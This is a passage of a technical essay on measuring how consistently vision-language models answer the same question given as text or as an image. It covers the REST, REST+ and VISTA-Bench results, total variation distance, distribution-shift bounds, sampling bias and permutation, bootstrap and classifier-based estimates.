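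Van Sprang and colleagues used three scores to compare the text, image and mixed forms of REST. The *Render-Equivalence Rate* (RER) measures how often the model's answers agree across all three forms. The *Cross-Modality Failure Rate* (CFR) measures how often the model fails in one form on questions it can solve in another. *Max Modal Coverage* (MMC) is the share of questions it can solve in at least one form.

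- RER = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions
- CFR = questions answered correctly in one or two forms / questions answered correctly in at least one form
- MMC = questions answered correctly in at least one form / all questions

Five invented questions show how the scores behave:

| Question | Right answer | Text | Image | Mixed | Same in all forms? | Correct forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
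| 1 | B | B | B | B | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | C | A | No | 2 |
| 3 | A | D | D | D | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | D | B | D | B | No | 1 |
| 5 | A | B | B | C | No | 0 |

The answers to questions 1 and 3 are the same in all forms, so RER is 2/5, or 40%. The model solves questions 1, 2 and 4 in at least one form, which makes MMC 3/5, or 60%. Of these three questions, it fails on 2 and 4 in some other form, so CFR is 2/3, or about 67%.

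Question 3 raises RER even though the model is wrong every time. Question 5 lowers RER but doesn't affect CFR, which leaves out questions the model never solves. Van Sprang and colleagues exclude them because they consider such failures a lack of ability rather than inconsistency. But the model is still inconsistent for someone who uploads a document and gets a different wrong answer from the one the text would have produced.

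RER also differs from text-image agreement because it requires the mixed form to agree too. In the table, the text and image forms disagree only on question 4, so the average total variation distance between them is 0.20, while 1 − RER is 0.60. In general, 1 − RER is an upper limit on the disagreement between any two forms. GPT-5-mini had an RER of 90.7% on the questions it transcribed correctly, so its text and image answers differed on at most 9.3% of them. For Phi-4, a small model with an RER of 14.9%, the limit is 85.1%, which is too loose to be useful.

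A model that picks one of four options at random, separately for each form, has an expected RER of 6.25%. It would find the right answer in at least one form 58% of the time, and its CFR would be about 97%. The smallest DeepSeek model scored close to these values, with an RER of 6.6% and a CFR of 98.0%. This is only a rough comparison, because the model's averages also include open questions, where random answers would rarely match. But its accuracy on MMLU, where every question has four options, was between 25% and 30%, so it may have been doing little more than guessing.

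Van Sprang and colleagues interpret a high MMC as unused potential. On GSM-Symbolic, whose open questions make lucky guesses unlikely, Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three, a CFR of 57%. This potential would be hard to use because nobody knows in advance which form suits which question. Three attempts also give a model more chances to be right than one, so a useful control would be to give it three differently worded text versions of each question and measure how much its coverage rises without a change of modality.

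### How the choice of outcomes changes the distance

Every distance depends on which answers count as different. One can compare whole responses, the option each response chooses (A, B, C or D), or only whether that option is correct. Comparing options treats all responses that choose the same option as one outcome. Comparing correctness also treats all the wrong options as one outcome.

Merging answers can only lower the total variation distance or leave it unchanged. When two answers merge, the formula adds their differences before taking the absolute value, so the distance falls if the differences have opposite signs and offset each other, and otherwise stays the same. For example, merging Mercury and Venus into "a planet closer to the Sun than Earth" lowers the distance for the planet question from 0.25 to 0.05. KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence also cannot rise when outcomes merge.

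Suppose the model answers the planet question either with a letter alone or with a letter and one fixed sentence of explanation. It gives the letter alone 80% of the time when it reads the text and 30% of the time when it reads the image, whichever option it chooses. There are now eight possible responses, and the three ways of comparing them give three values:

| What counts as a different outcome | Total variation distance |
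|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.50 |
| Chosen option | 0.25 |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.20 |

The first value reflects the difference in length, since the probability of answering with the letter alone falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The last comes from Venus, the right answer, whose probability rises from 0.20 with the text to 0.40 with the image. If Mars had been the right answer, the model would have been correct 5% of the time with either input, so the distance for correctness would have been 0, even though the distance between the options would still have been 0.25.

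For a model that reasons at length, the distance between whole responses soon approaches 1. Imagine that a reply involves 500 independent choices between two wordings, and that the model picks the first wording 55% of the time when it reads the text and 45% of the time when it reads the image. The distance for each choice is only 0.10. The distance for the whole reply follows from a quantity called the Hellinger affinity:

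affinity = sum over all outcomes of √(P(outcome) × Q(outcome))

The affinity is never smaller than the overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. Affinities multiply across independent choices, which Gibbs and Su list among the measure's advantages. A single choice has an affinity of about 0.995, so 500 choices have an affinity of about 0.08. The overlap between the whole replies is therefore at most about 0.08 and the distance at least about 0.92, even if every reply ends with the same option. Real word choices depend on one another, so the figure will differ, but small changes in wording accumulate in the same way.

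The right level of comparison depends on what someone wants to know. Comparing whole responses is useful when their length affects the cost. If an automated system reads only the chosen option, comparing the options is enough. Comparing correctness is enough for exam results, but it misses a change from one wrong answer to another, which matters if the two answers lead to different decisions.

Benchmarks also merge outcomes when they extract the final answer from a reply. Merging "5", "x = 5" and "The answer is 5" is sensible because they differ only in formatting. Van Sprang and colleagues extract answers with pattern-matching rules and count replies in an invalid format as incorrect. They also limit replies to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for the equation puzzles. A model that writes longer replies to images could reach this limit more often and be marked wrong on questions it would have answered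 correctly with a higher limit.

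## How the choice of data changes the measured gap

The planet question gave a distance of 0.25 for a single matched pair. Describing a model's overall consistency requires an average over many pairs, and that average depends on which pairs are included. A model might give identical answers from a scanned invoice and its typed text, but very different answers from a page of small handwriting and its transcript.

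### The gap as an average over a population

Let an item *x* consist of a content, a question about it and a rendering, meaning the font, size, resolution and layout of the image. The data distribution D gives each item a probability, for example how often it turns up in a company's inbox. P_x is the model's answer distribution when it reads the text of item *x*, and Q_x is its answer distribution when it reads the image. The cross-modal gap is then

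gap(D) = sum over all items of D(x) × TV(P_x, Q_x)

Suppose 90% of the items are clear scans with a distance of 0.02 each, and 10% are blurred photographs with a distance of 0.32 each. The gap is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

This average is also a total variation distance in its own right. Draw an item from D, let the model answer it from the text, and write down the item together with the answer *a*. This record has probability D(x) × P_x(a). If the model reads the image instead, the record has probability D(x) × Q_x(a). The distance between the two distributions of records is

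½ × sum over x and a of |D(x)P_x(a) − D(x)Q_x(a)| = sum over x of D(x) × TV(P_x, Q_x) = gap(D)

The factor D(x) can move outside the absolute value because the items have the same probabilities in both cases.

The guessing game from the single question therefore also applies to the whole population. If a fair coin decides whether the model reads the text or the image, an observer who sees the item and one answer can guess the modality correctly with probability at most (1 + gap)/2. For a gap of 0.05, the limit is 52.5%, even if the observer knows all the model's probabilities. An observer who sees several answers to the same item can guess more accurately.

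The observer has to know which rendering belongs to the item, even when the model read the text. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time when it reads the text, always when it reads an image in one font, and never when it reads an image in another. If both fonts are equally common, half of the image answers are also "yes" overall. An observer who doesn't know the font can then only guess at random whether the model read the text or an image, even though the gap is 0.5.

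### Why pooled answers can hide the gap

It is tempting to compare overall answer frequencies, because this needs no matching of individual answers. Suppose a model decides whether two invoices are overdue:

| | From the text | From the image |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1 | Yes | No |
| Invoice 2 | No | Yes |
| Share of "yes" | 50% | 50% |

The pooled frequencies are identical, but the model changed its answer on both invoices, so the gap is 1. Pooling discards which item each answer belongs to. Like any merging of outcomes, this can lower the distance but never raise it, so the gap is at least as large as the pooled difference. A pooled difference of zero is therefore compatible with a gap of any size.

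The accuracy gap is also a pooled comparison of correct and incorrect answers. On REST+, the extension of REST by van Sprang and colleagues, InternVL3-14B answered 82.1% of the questions correctly from text and 82.0% from images. Yet on 30.7% of the questions, the model's answer from at least one of ten renderings differed from its answer from text.

Splitting the data into groups reveals some of the changes that cancel out in the pooled score. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which scored 61.9% with typed questions and 61.6% with the same questions as images, a difference of only 0.3 points. Images raised its accuracy by 1.4 points on perception questions and 1.8 on one set of knowledge questions, but lowered it by 3.0 on reasoning questions and 1.4 on the other knowledge questions. The average of these changes, ignoring sign and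 weighted by group size, is 1.8 points, so at least 1.8% of the answers must have changed between right and wrong. The true share may be much higher because changes can also cancel within a group.

### What a result allows for other data

Someone who measures the gap on one data distribution, D, usually wants to know about another, D′. The difference between the two gaps is

gap(D′) − gap(D) = sum over all items of [D′(x) − D(x)] × TV(P_x, Q_x)

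Every distance in this sum lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest if the distance is 1 for each item that is more probable under D′ and 0 for all others. It then equals the total probability that D′ adds to those items, which is the total variation distance between D and D′. The same argument works in the other direction, so

|gap(D′) − gap(D)| ≤ TV(D, D′)

Suppose the benchmark with 90% clear scans and 10% blurred photographs is used to estimate the gap for an app where 40% of uploads are blurred. Assume that clear scans have the same distribution in both places, and that blurred photographs do too. The distance between the two data distributions is 0.30, so if the gap is 0.05 on the benchmark, it could be as high as 0.35 in the app. If the gaps are known to be 0.02 for clear scans and 0.32 for blurred photographs, reweighting them gives the app's exact gap, 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.14.

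The bound is useless when D and D′ have no items in common, as with exam questions and a hospital's letters. Their distance is then 1, so the bound allows any gap. Applying a result from one to the other requires either assuming that the model treats both kinds of item alike or measuring the gap again on the new data.

A second bound uses ratios. If no item is more than *c* times as probable under D′ as under D, then gap(D′) is at most *c* × gap(D). Blurred photographs are four times as common in the app, so the gap there is at most 0.20, a tighter bound than 0.35.

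Looking only at a subgroup is a special case. If a group makes up a share *s* of the data, restricting the data to that group makes each of its items 1/*s* times as probable. One can also see the result by splitting the average:

gap(D) = *s* × gap in the group + (1 − *s*) × gap outside it

The second term can't be negative, so the gap in the group is at most gap(D)/*s*. If the average gap is 0.02, the gap in a group that makes up 5% of the data can be as high as 0.40, which happens when the model is perfectly consistent on everything else. In a group that makes up 2% or less, the gap can be as high as 1. The group can be a type of document, a language or the people who tend to submit a certain kind of file.

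### Means, quantiles, worst cases and groups

Three invented models with the same average distance, 0.02, show what an average can hide. Handwritten pages make up 5% of the data. Model A has a distance of 0.02 on every item. Model B has a distance of 0.40 on handwritten pages and 0 on everything else. Model C has a distance of 1 on 2% of the items, spread evenly over all kinds of page, and 0 on the rest.

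| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (the gap) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90th percentile | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst item | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gap on handwritten pages | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The 90th percentile makes B and C look better than A because their inconsistency falls outside the 90% of items it covers. The 99th percentile would show this inconsistency, but estimating it takes far more data. The worst item's inconsistency separates the models clearly, but one faulty pair can push it to 1. Adding items can raise this maximum but never lower it, so maximums from benchmarks of different sizes aren't comparable.

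The mean of the worst 5% is the largest gap that any group that makes up 5% of the data could have. It needs no labels, which is useful when nobody knows where the problem lies. However, it cannot distinguish B, whose inconsistency falls entirely on one kind of page, from C, whose inconsistency is scattered. Only the gap for each group can distinguish them, and it requires someone to have labelled the handwritten pages.

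If researchers record one answer per input at temperature 0, each item's distance is either 0 or 1, so quantiles and worst cases are not very informative. By rendering each question several ways, they can instead calculate the share of renderings that change its answer, which can fall between 0 and 1.

### REST+: ten pictures of each question

REST+ varies the rendering while keeping the question fixed. Van Sprang and colleagues took 10% of the questions in each MMLU subject (1,085 questions), after applying the same limits on length and LaTeX as in REST. They rendered each question in three fonts (DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font) at 50, 100 and 200 DPI. A tenth version used coloured text in DejaVu Sans at 200 DPI. They checked by eye that all three fonts were legible at 50 DPI. Each model answered each question once from text and once from each of the ten images, and also transcribed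 each image, for 21 requests per question.

The score is again a Render-Equivalence Rate, but the text answer now has to match the answers to all ten images. For a deterministic model, 1 minus this score takes the worst case over renderings and averages it over questions, whereas the cross-modal gap averages over renderings too. When a question fails the test, between one and ten of the images may have changed the answer, so InternVL3-14B's failure rate of 30.7% shows only that its gap is between 0.03 and 0.31.

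The table gives agreement rates on questions that the models transcribed correctly, with each model's rank among the fifteen in brackets.

| Model | REST, all four datasets | REST, MMLU only | REST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% (1) | 85.8% (1) | 67.6% (3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% (2) | 84.5% (2) | 65.7% (4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% (3) | 83.3% (3) | 69.4% (2) |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% (4) | 81.7% (4) | 72.1% (1) |
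| Gemma-3-12B | 75.8% (5) | 69.8% (9) | 53.2% (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% (9) | 74.9% (6) | 63.8% (5) |

The drop in scores from REST to REST+ does not measure how much less consistent the models became, because REST requires three matching answers and REST+ requires eleven. If each image independently had a 3% chance of changing the answer, a model would score only 74% on REST+. REST+ also covers only MMLU, while the main REST score averages four datasets.

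The middle column helps separate these two changes. Gemini rises from ninth to sixth on MMLU alone because it did badly on the equation puzzles and school maths problems that REST+ leaves out. Gemma falls from fifth to ninth because its fourth place on the equation puzzles had raised its average over the four datasets. Most of these two models' movement therefore comes from the choice of questions. The top four models keep their order on MMLU, so their reversal on REST+ probably comes from the extra renderings, although REST+ also drops the mixed form.

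Resolution accounts for part of this reversal. At 200 DPI, GPT-5-mini scores 84.0% and InternVL3-14B 82.2%, but at 50 DPI, GPT-5-mini scores 75.1% and InternVL3-14B 78.4%. InternVL3 uses about 1,600 vision tokens per image at all three resolutions, whereas Qwen2.5-VL uses an average of 978 at 200 DPI and 106 at 50 DPI. The differences between GPT-5-mini and InternVL3-14B are small for a test of this size, but they show that the choice of resolutions can determine which model ranks first.

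Van Sprang and colleagues also report that every model did better with at least one text colour than with black. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, reached 86.8% with red text and 81.9% with black. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each question appeared in only one of six colours. Each colour's figure therefore comes from about 180 questions, while the figure for black comes from the whole set. If the questions shown in red happened to be easier, most models would score higher with red even if colour had no effect. With so few questions per colour, the highest of the six scores would also tend to exceed the score for black by chance. Comparing each coloured question with the same question in black would show whether colour itself makes a difference.

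Font made little difference in REST+. Most models' accuracy on correctly transcribed images varied by no more than two percentage points between fonts. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found differences of up to 47 points among a default font, the same font with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font called Priestacy, which caused the largest drop.

The results more likely differ because of the fonts than because of the metric. Priestacy is much harder to read than anything in REST+, so font could change accuracy by 47 points in Sun and colleagues' test and still have no effect in van Sprang and colleagues' test. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. But the REST+ results include accuracy by font, and it barely changes for most models, even without the transcription filter.

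### VISTA-Bench: one picture, many styles

VISTA-Bench spreads its renderings across questions. Liu and colleagues began with about 4,000 candidates from existing benchmarks and kept 1,500, nearly all multiple-choice. A thousand of them are about a separate picture, such as a photograph or diagram, which the model gets in both conditions. Only the question changes from typed text to an image. The other 500 are knowledge questions with no separate picture.

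Each question appears in one of four fonts (Arial, Times New Roman, Cambria and the handwriting-style Brush Script) and at one of four sizes from 9 to 48 points. The images are 800 pixels wide, and one point equals about one pixel. The mix is uneven, with 37% of the questions in 9-point type and 32% in Brush Script.

Liu and colleagues tested more than 30 models and reported gaps in accuracy, which can understate the cross-modal gap but not overstate it. Accuracy dropped by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11.7 for GPT-5.2 and 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT, a small open model.

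These averages depend heavily on the mix of renderings. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had an overall gap of 3.1 points, but the gap was more than twice that in 9-point type (7.7 points) and larger still in Brush Script (9.2). If the 7.7 comes from the questions assigned to 9-point type, the remaining questions must average only about 0.3 points, so a benchmark without that size would have shown almost no gap for this model.

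In separate experiments, the researchers rendered whole benchmarks at different sizes. The table gives the accuracy gaps of two Qwen models in percentage points. A minus sign means the model did better with the rendered question. MMBench asks questions about pictures.

| Type size | Qwen3-VL-32B on MMBench | Qwen3.5-397B on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pt | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| 16 pt | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 32 pt | 1.1 | −1.0 |
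| 48 pt | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 64 pt | 0.8 | 1.9 |

For the smaller model, the accuracy gap shrinks from 5.9 percentage points at the smallest font size to 0.8 at the largest. The larger model matches its text accuracy even with 9-point type but falls 1.9 percentage points below it with 64-point type, perhaps because large type breaks the text into many short lines.

The effect of font also depends on type size. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on MMLU from text. In 16-point type, its gap was 7.5 percentage points in Arial and 11.5 in Brush Script. In 48-point type, the gaps were 1.7 and 2.0. The handwriting-style font hardly mattered at the larger size, so reporting an effect of font without the size would be misleading. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the MMLU gap ranged from 4.3 percentage points in Arial to 10.6 in Brush Script.

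Even the width of the image can change which model has the smaller gap. At the standard width of 800 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B had a smaller gap than InternVL3.5-8B, 6.7 points against 9.1. At 512 pixels, InternVL had the smaller gap, 7.2 points against 8.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that layout changes the size of the gap but does not remove it, and this holds for all the layouts they tried.

The selection of questions matters too. Liu and colleagues calculated results for three sizes of the benchmark:

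| Accuracy gap | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 1,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.8 points | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.8 points | 4.6 points | 9.1 points |

They take this as a reason to prefer the full set, because smaller subsets give unstable results. But if the smaller sets are contained in the larger ones, InternVL's gap on the last 500 questions must be about 18 points, compared with 4.6 on the first 1,000. Random variation is unlikely to produce such a large difference, so the added questions were probably of a different kind. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the result more precise, but not more representative of anyone's actual uploads.

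### What filters for short and readable items remove

Every filter replaces D with a different distribution. If a filter keeps a share *k* of the items, the gap on the full data is

gap(D) = *k* × gap on the kept items + (1 − *k*) × gap on the removed items

Suppose a benchmark keeps 80% of the items and finds a gap of 0.05 on them. The gap on the full set could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the unmeasured 20%.

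The 800-character limit in REST and REST+ is roughly 130 English words, which excludes contracts, letters of more than a few paragraphs and most full pages. Their ban on LaTeX removes much of the typeset mathematics that students photograph. VISTA-Bench keeps formulas and has no such length limit, but its questions are mostly short too, and half of its question images are less than 190 pixels high. The gap may even reverse on long documents. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most models did better with real article pages than with the text of those pages.

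The transcription filter, which leaves each model with its own set of questions, can also change the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 94.3% of the REST+ images perfectly at 200 DPI but only 57.4% at 50 DPI. Removing the filter lowers its score from 65.7% to 45.8%, which would drop it from fourth place to ninth. Without the filter, it scored much lower in Courier New (54.9%) than in DejaVu Sans (74.7%), but with the filter it scored slightly higher in Courier New.

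The filter can even make a model score higher on low-resolution images than on high-resolution ones. On the questions it transcribed correctly, Gemma-3-12B scored 73.0% at 50 DPI and 65.7% at 200 DPI. Without the filter, the scores were 62.5% and 63.6%. The questions it could still read at low resolution were probably easier. Filtering may also leave fewer renderings per question to compare, which makes full agreement more likely.

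To check readability, Liu and colleagues instead had a model, Qwen3-VL-32B, compare each image with its source text, and they sent every image with less than a perfect score to a person. In a trial on 200 images, the model agreed with human judges 75% of the time, and most of its errors were too strict, for example with small type. Without the human check, the filter would have discarded images that are readable to people but difficult for models, which are the most likely to reveal a gap.

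To compare models fairly under a transcription filter, researchers can score all of them on only the images that every model transcribed correctly. All models are then tested on the same data, but one model that transcribes poorly can reduce that data to the easiest items.

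## Estimating the gap from a finite number of answers

The calculations so far assumed that both answer distributions were known. In practice, an evaluator has either the probabilities the model assigned to the options or a collection of replies. The distance for one item can be calculated directly from the probabilities, but the obvious estimate from replies alone is too high, sometimes by more than the gap itself.

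### When the option probabilities are available

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, and some commercial services return them. If the model replies with a single letter and no reasoning, each item needs only two requests per option order, one with the text and one with the image:

1. Use the same prompt for both forms. The instruction and any sample answer keep their wording and their place, and only the content changes form.
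2. Begin the model's reply with a phrase that leads straight into the letter.
3. Record the probability of each option letter, adding up variants such as "B" with and without a leading space. Put all the remaining probability into a fifth outcome, "invalid".
4. Repeat with the options in other orders, and translate each letter back into the option it stood for.
5. Calculate the total variation distance for each item and order, then average.

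Counting "invalid" as a fifth outcome preserves a difference that rescaling would hide. Suppose the four letters receive a total probability of 0.98 from the text and 0.70 from the image, in the same proportions. If the letter probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the distance is 0. With the "invalid" outcome, it is 0.28, which is how much less likely the model is to give a usable answer from the image.

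Option order matters because models can favour certain positions, and the preference may depend on the form. Roh and colleagues note that MMBench rotates its options for this reason. For example, if a model always picks the first option when it reads the image and the last when it reads the text, the distance is 1 in every order. Averaging each form's probabilities over four rotations of the options before calculating the distance would make both distributions uniform and reduce the distance to 0. Calculating the distance for each order and then averaging, as in step 5, gives 1.

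Some tests have no option letters. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, calculated the log-probability of each full answer and divided it by the answer's length to avoid penalizing long answers. This works for choosing an answer, but the results are not answer probabilities. For example, a four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 0.13, yet after the division it scores higher than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2. A predictive distribution needs the undivided probabilities.

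Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using token probabilities wherever an evaluation allows them, because they remove the randomness of sampling. The choice of items still adds uncertainty. The standard error of the mean distance is the standard deviation of the items' distances divided by the square root of the number of items. With 1,000 independent items and a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.006.

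Even the probabilities vary a little between runs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same typed questions 50 times on several open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, while varying the other questions in the batch. Changing the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. For about 90% of the token probabilities they tracked, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 percentage points, but for roughly 1% the range reached 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where those of the option letters lie when a model is unsure. Running the text version twice shows how much of a small distance could come from this variation.

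### When only replies are available

If a service hides the probabilities or the model reasons first, the evaluator has to collect repeated answers:

1. Set the temperature that users will get.
2. For each item, request *n* answers from the image, *n* from the text and another *n* from the same text. Make every request separately, and mix the three kinds in random order.
3. Extract the chosen option with the same rules for every reply, without telling the program which form the reply came from. Count refusals, cut-off replies and replies with no recognisable option as "invalid", and note how many there are of each.
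4. Divide the counts by *n* and put the resulting frequencies into the formula for total variation distance. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers vary less, unless the lower setting is itself the subject. In his example, the probabilities of a correct answer on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature 0 rounds each one to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It also discards the distributions whose difference the gap is meant to measure.

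The random order in step 2 protects against changes at the provider. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the published weights and found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights. If an evaluator ran all the texts on Monday and all the images on Friday, an unannounced change in between would look like an effect of the modality.

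Answer extraction can also create a gap. Suppose the program looks for "Answer: B", but in 20% of replies to images the model writes "Based on the image, it is B". If the replies are otherwise alike, the measured distance is 0.20, even though the model chooses each option as often from images as from text. Reading a sample of the replies marked invalid in each form would reveal the mistake. Dropping those replies would hide it, along with any real refusals.

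### Why a few answers exaggerate the distance

Counting disagreements between single answers gives the plug-in estimate with *n* = 1. For the planet question it averages about 0.60, and even two answers to the same text differ 46.5% of the time. More answers bring both figures down towards the true values:

| Answers per form | Text against image (true distance 0.25) | Text against text (true distance 0) | Difference |
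|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.465 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

(These are averages over many repetitions. The first two rows are exact, and the others use a normal approximation.)

The estimate is too high because it adds up absolute differences, so chance errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Whether chance produces one too many "Mercury" answers from the text or one too few, the error counts as distance.

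For two identical uniform distributions over four options, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Each option's observed frequency has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75/*n*, so the difference between two such frequencies has a variance of 0.375/*n*. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding this up over four options and halving gives

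average plug-in estimate ≈ 0.98 / √*n*

The true distance is 0, but the estimate averages about 0.30 with ten answers per side and about 0.10 with a hundred. Getting that average below 0.02 would take about 2,400 answers per side for every item.

Averaging over items does not remove the upward bias, because every item's estimate has it. With 1,000 such items and ten answers per side, the average would be 0.31 with a margin of error of about 0.01, which does not account for the bias.

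Unlike total variation distance, accuracy can be estimated without bias from one answer per question, because its errors go both ways and cancel across questions. In an example with evenly spread difficulty, Miller finds that going from one answer per question to six removes 5/9 of the variance, and that no number of answers could remove more than 2/3. Someone measuring accuracy may therefore reasonably stop at six, but six is far too few for estimating a total variation distance directly.

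The bias also depends on how much a model's answers vary from sample to sample. Even if the form has no effect on the answers, the estimate is positive on average for a model whose answers vary, whereas it is exactly 0 for a model that always gives the same answer to both forms. Ranking models by disagreement between single sampled answers therefore partly ranks them by this variability.

*Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) establishes how accurately any method can estimate the sum of absolute differences between two distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. With *S* possible outcomes and *n* samples from each distribution, the plug-in estimate has a worst-case error of order √(*S*/*n*), so *n* has to be much larger than *S* for the error to be small. The paper's estimator performs about as well with *n* samples as the plug-in estimate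 does with *n* ln *n*. This is the best possible worst-case improvement, up to a constant factor, and it matters most when there are many outcomes.

### Baselines and an upper limit

Comparing the second batch of text answers with the first shows how large an estimate chance alone produces. The batches must all contain the same number of answers because the bias depends on *n*. Subtracting the text-against-text distance from the text-against-image distance, as in the last column of the table, removes too much because the bias shrinks when the two distributions differ. With ten answers, the subtraction gives 0.118, well below the true 0.25.

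On average, the corrected figure is no larger than the true distance. In the planet example, where the true distance is 0.25, the best coupling links each image answer to an answer in the second text batch so that the two differ with probability 0.25. On average, a quarter of the linked answers differ, so replacing the second text batch with the image batch can raise the distance to the first text batch by at most 0.25 on average. The corrected gap over a whole population of items is likewise a lower limit on average.

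An upper limit comes from counting how often answers agree. In the planet example, two text answers agree with probability 0.535, two image answers with probability 0.375, and one of each with probability 0.4025. The sum of the squared differences between the two distributions is then

0.535 + 0.375 − 2 × 0.4025 = 0.105

Gao and colleagues include this quantity among their test statistics. It contains no absolute values, so agreement counts estimate it without bias from as few as two answers per form. With *S* outcomes, the total variation distance is at most half the square root of the product of *S* and this sum, which is 0.32 for the four options here. If "invalid" replies occur, *S* is 5. Averaging the sums over the items before taking the square root gives an upper limit for the gap. With ten answers, the two calculations place the distance for the planet question between 0.12 and 0.32,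 apart from sampling error.

The text-against-text baseline is needed even at temperature 0, because identical requests can still produce different replies. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model produced 80 distinct replies in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies were identical once the software made each calculation independent of the batch.

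Repeating the exact text is also a lenient comparison, because any change to a prompt can change the reply. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), distinct replies made up about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's runs at temperature 0 when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when the researchers perturbed it. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9% and 27%. These counts treat any difference in wording as a new reply, so the chosen options would vary less.

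A second baseline compares the model's answers to the text with its answers to a paraphrase of the text. If the paraphrase changes the answers as much as the image does, the model is sensitive to presentation in general, and the effect may not be specific to images, though the cross-modal gap is still just as large. The paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the text, because a change in meaning would also change the answers.

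### Permutation tests and error bars

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain an observed distance. Suppose ten text answers to the planet question are seven A, two B and one C, and ten image answers are four A, four B, one C and one D. The plug-in distance is 0.30. The test pools the twenty answers, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the distance. Of all the ways to deal them, 55% give a distance of 0.30 or more, so these twenty answers are no evidence that the form matters.

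The test is much more sensitive over many items. The evaluator shuffles the labels "text" and "image" only within each item and recalculates the average distance, perhaps a thousand times. With fifty questions like this one and ten answers per form, the average with the original labels would be about 0.33 and the shuffled averages about 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.02. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

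A test can show only whether the distributions differ. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, point out that two real samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution, so a good test will detect even a very small difference if it has enough data. Measuring consistency therefore also requires an estimate of the gap's size, with its own error bar.

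The bootstrap provides an approximate 95% confidence interval. It draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the answers that belong to each item, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, where the standard error formula is enough, but it is convenient for a result such as the upper limit above, which takes a square root after averaging. The bootstrap measures the spread of the estimate but doesn't correct its bias, so if the plug-in figure is 0.31 when the true value is 0, the interval will lie around 0.31.

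Resampling the answers within each item as well would inflate the estimated distance further, because it adds a second round of sampling noise. For two identical uniform distributions with ten answers each, the bootstrapped distances would average about 0.43.

The bootstrap should resample items that share a source as a group. If ten questions concern the same contract, it should draw or omit all ten together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller shows that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons and grouped items.

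### A lower bound from a classifier

The observer who guesses whether an answer came from the text or the image also provides a way to estimate the distance. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, turn the limit on the observer's success rate, ½ + TV/2, into a lower bound that any guesser can supply:

TV ≥ 1 − 2 × error rate

The guesser can be any program that learns from examples. The evaluator trains it on some of the answers and measures its errors on the rest. Michel and Näf write the bound in terms of the accuracy for each form and subtract a margin for chance:

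TV ≥ accuracy on text answers + accuracy on image answers − 1 − margin

For the planet question, suppose we guess "text" when the answer is A and "image" otherwise. This rule is right for 70% of the text answers and 55% of the image answers, so without the margin the bound is 0.70 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.25, which is the true distance. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 times the standard error of the sum of the two accuracies. With 1,000 new answers per form, the bound is about 0.21. With 100 it is about 0.14, and with ten the margin is too large for the bound to be useful.

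Scoring the selected rule requires new answers. If the same answers are used both to select the best rule and to score it, the bound before the margin is applied equals the plug-in estimate and has the same upward bias.

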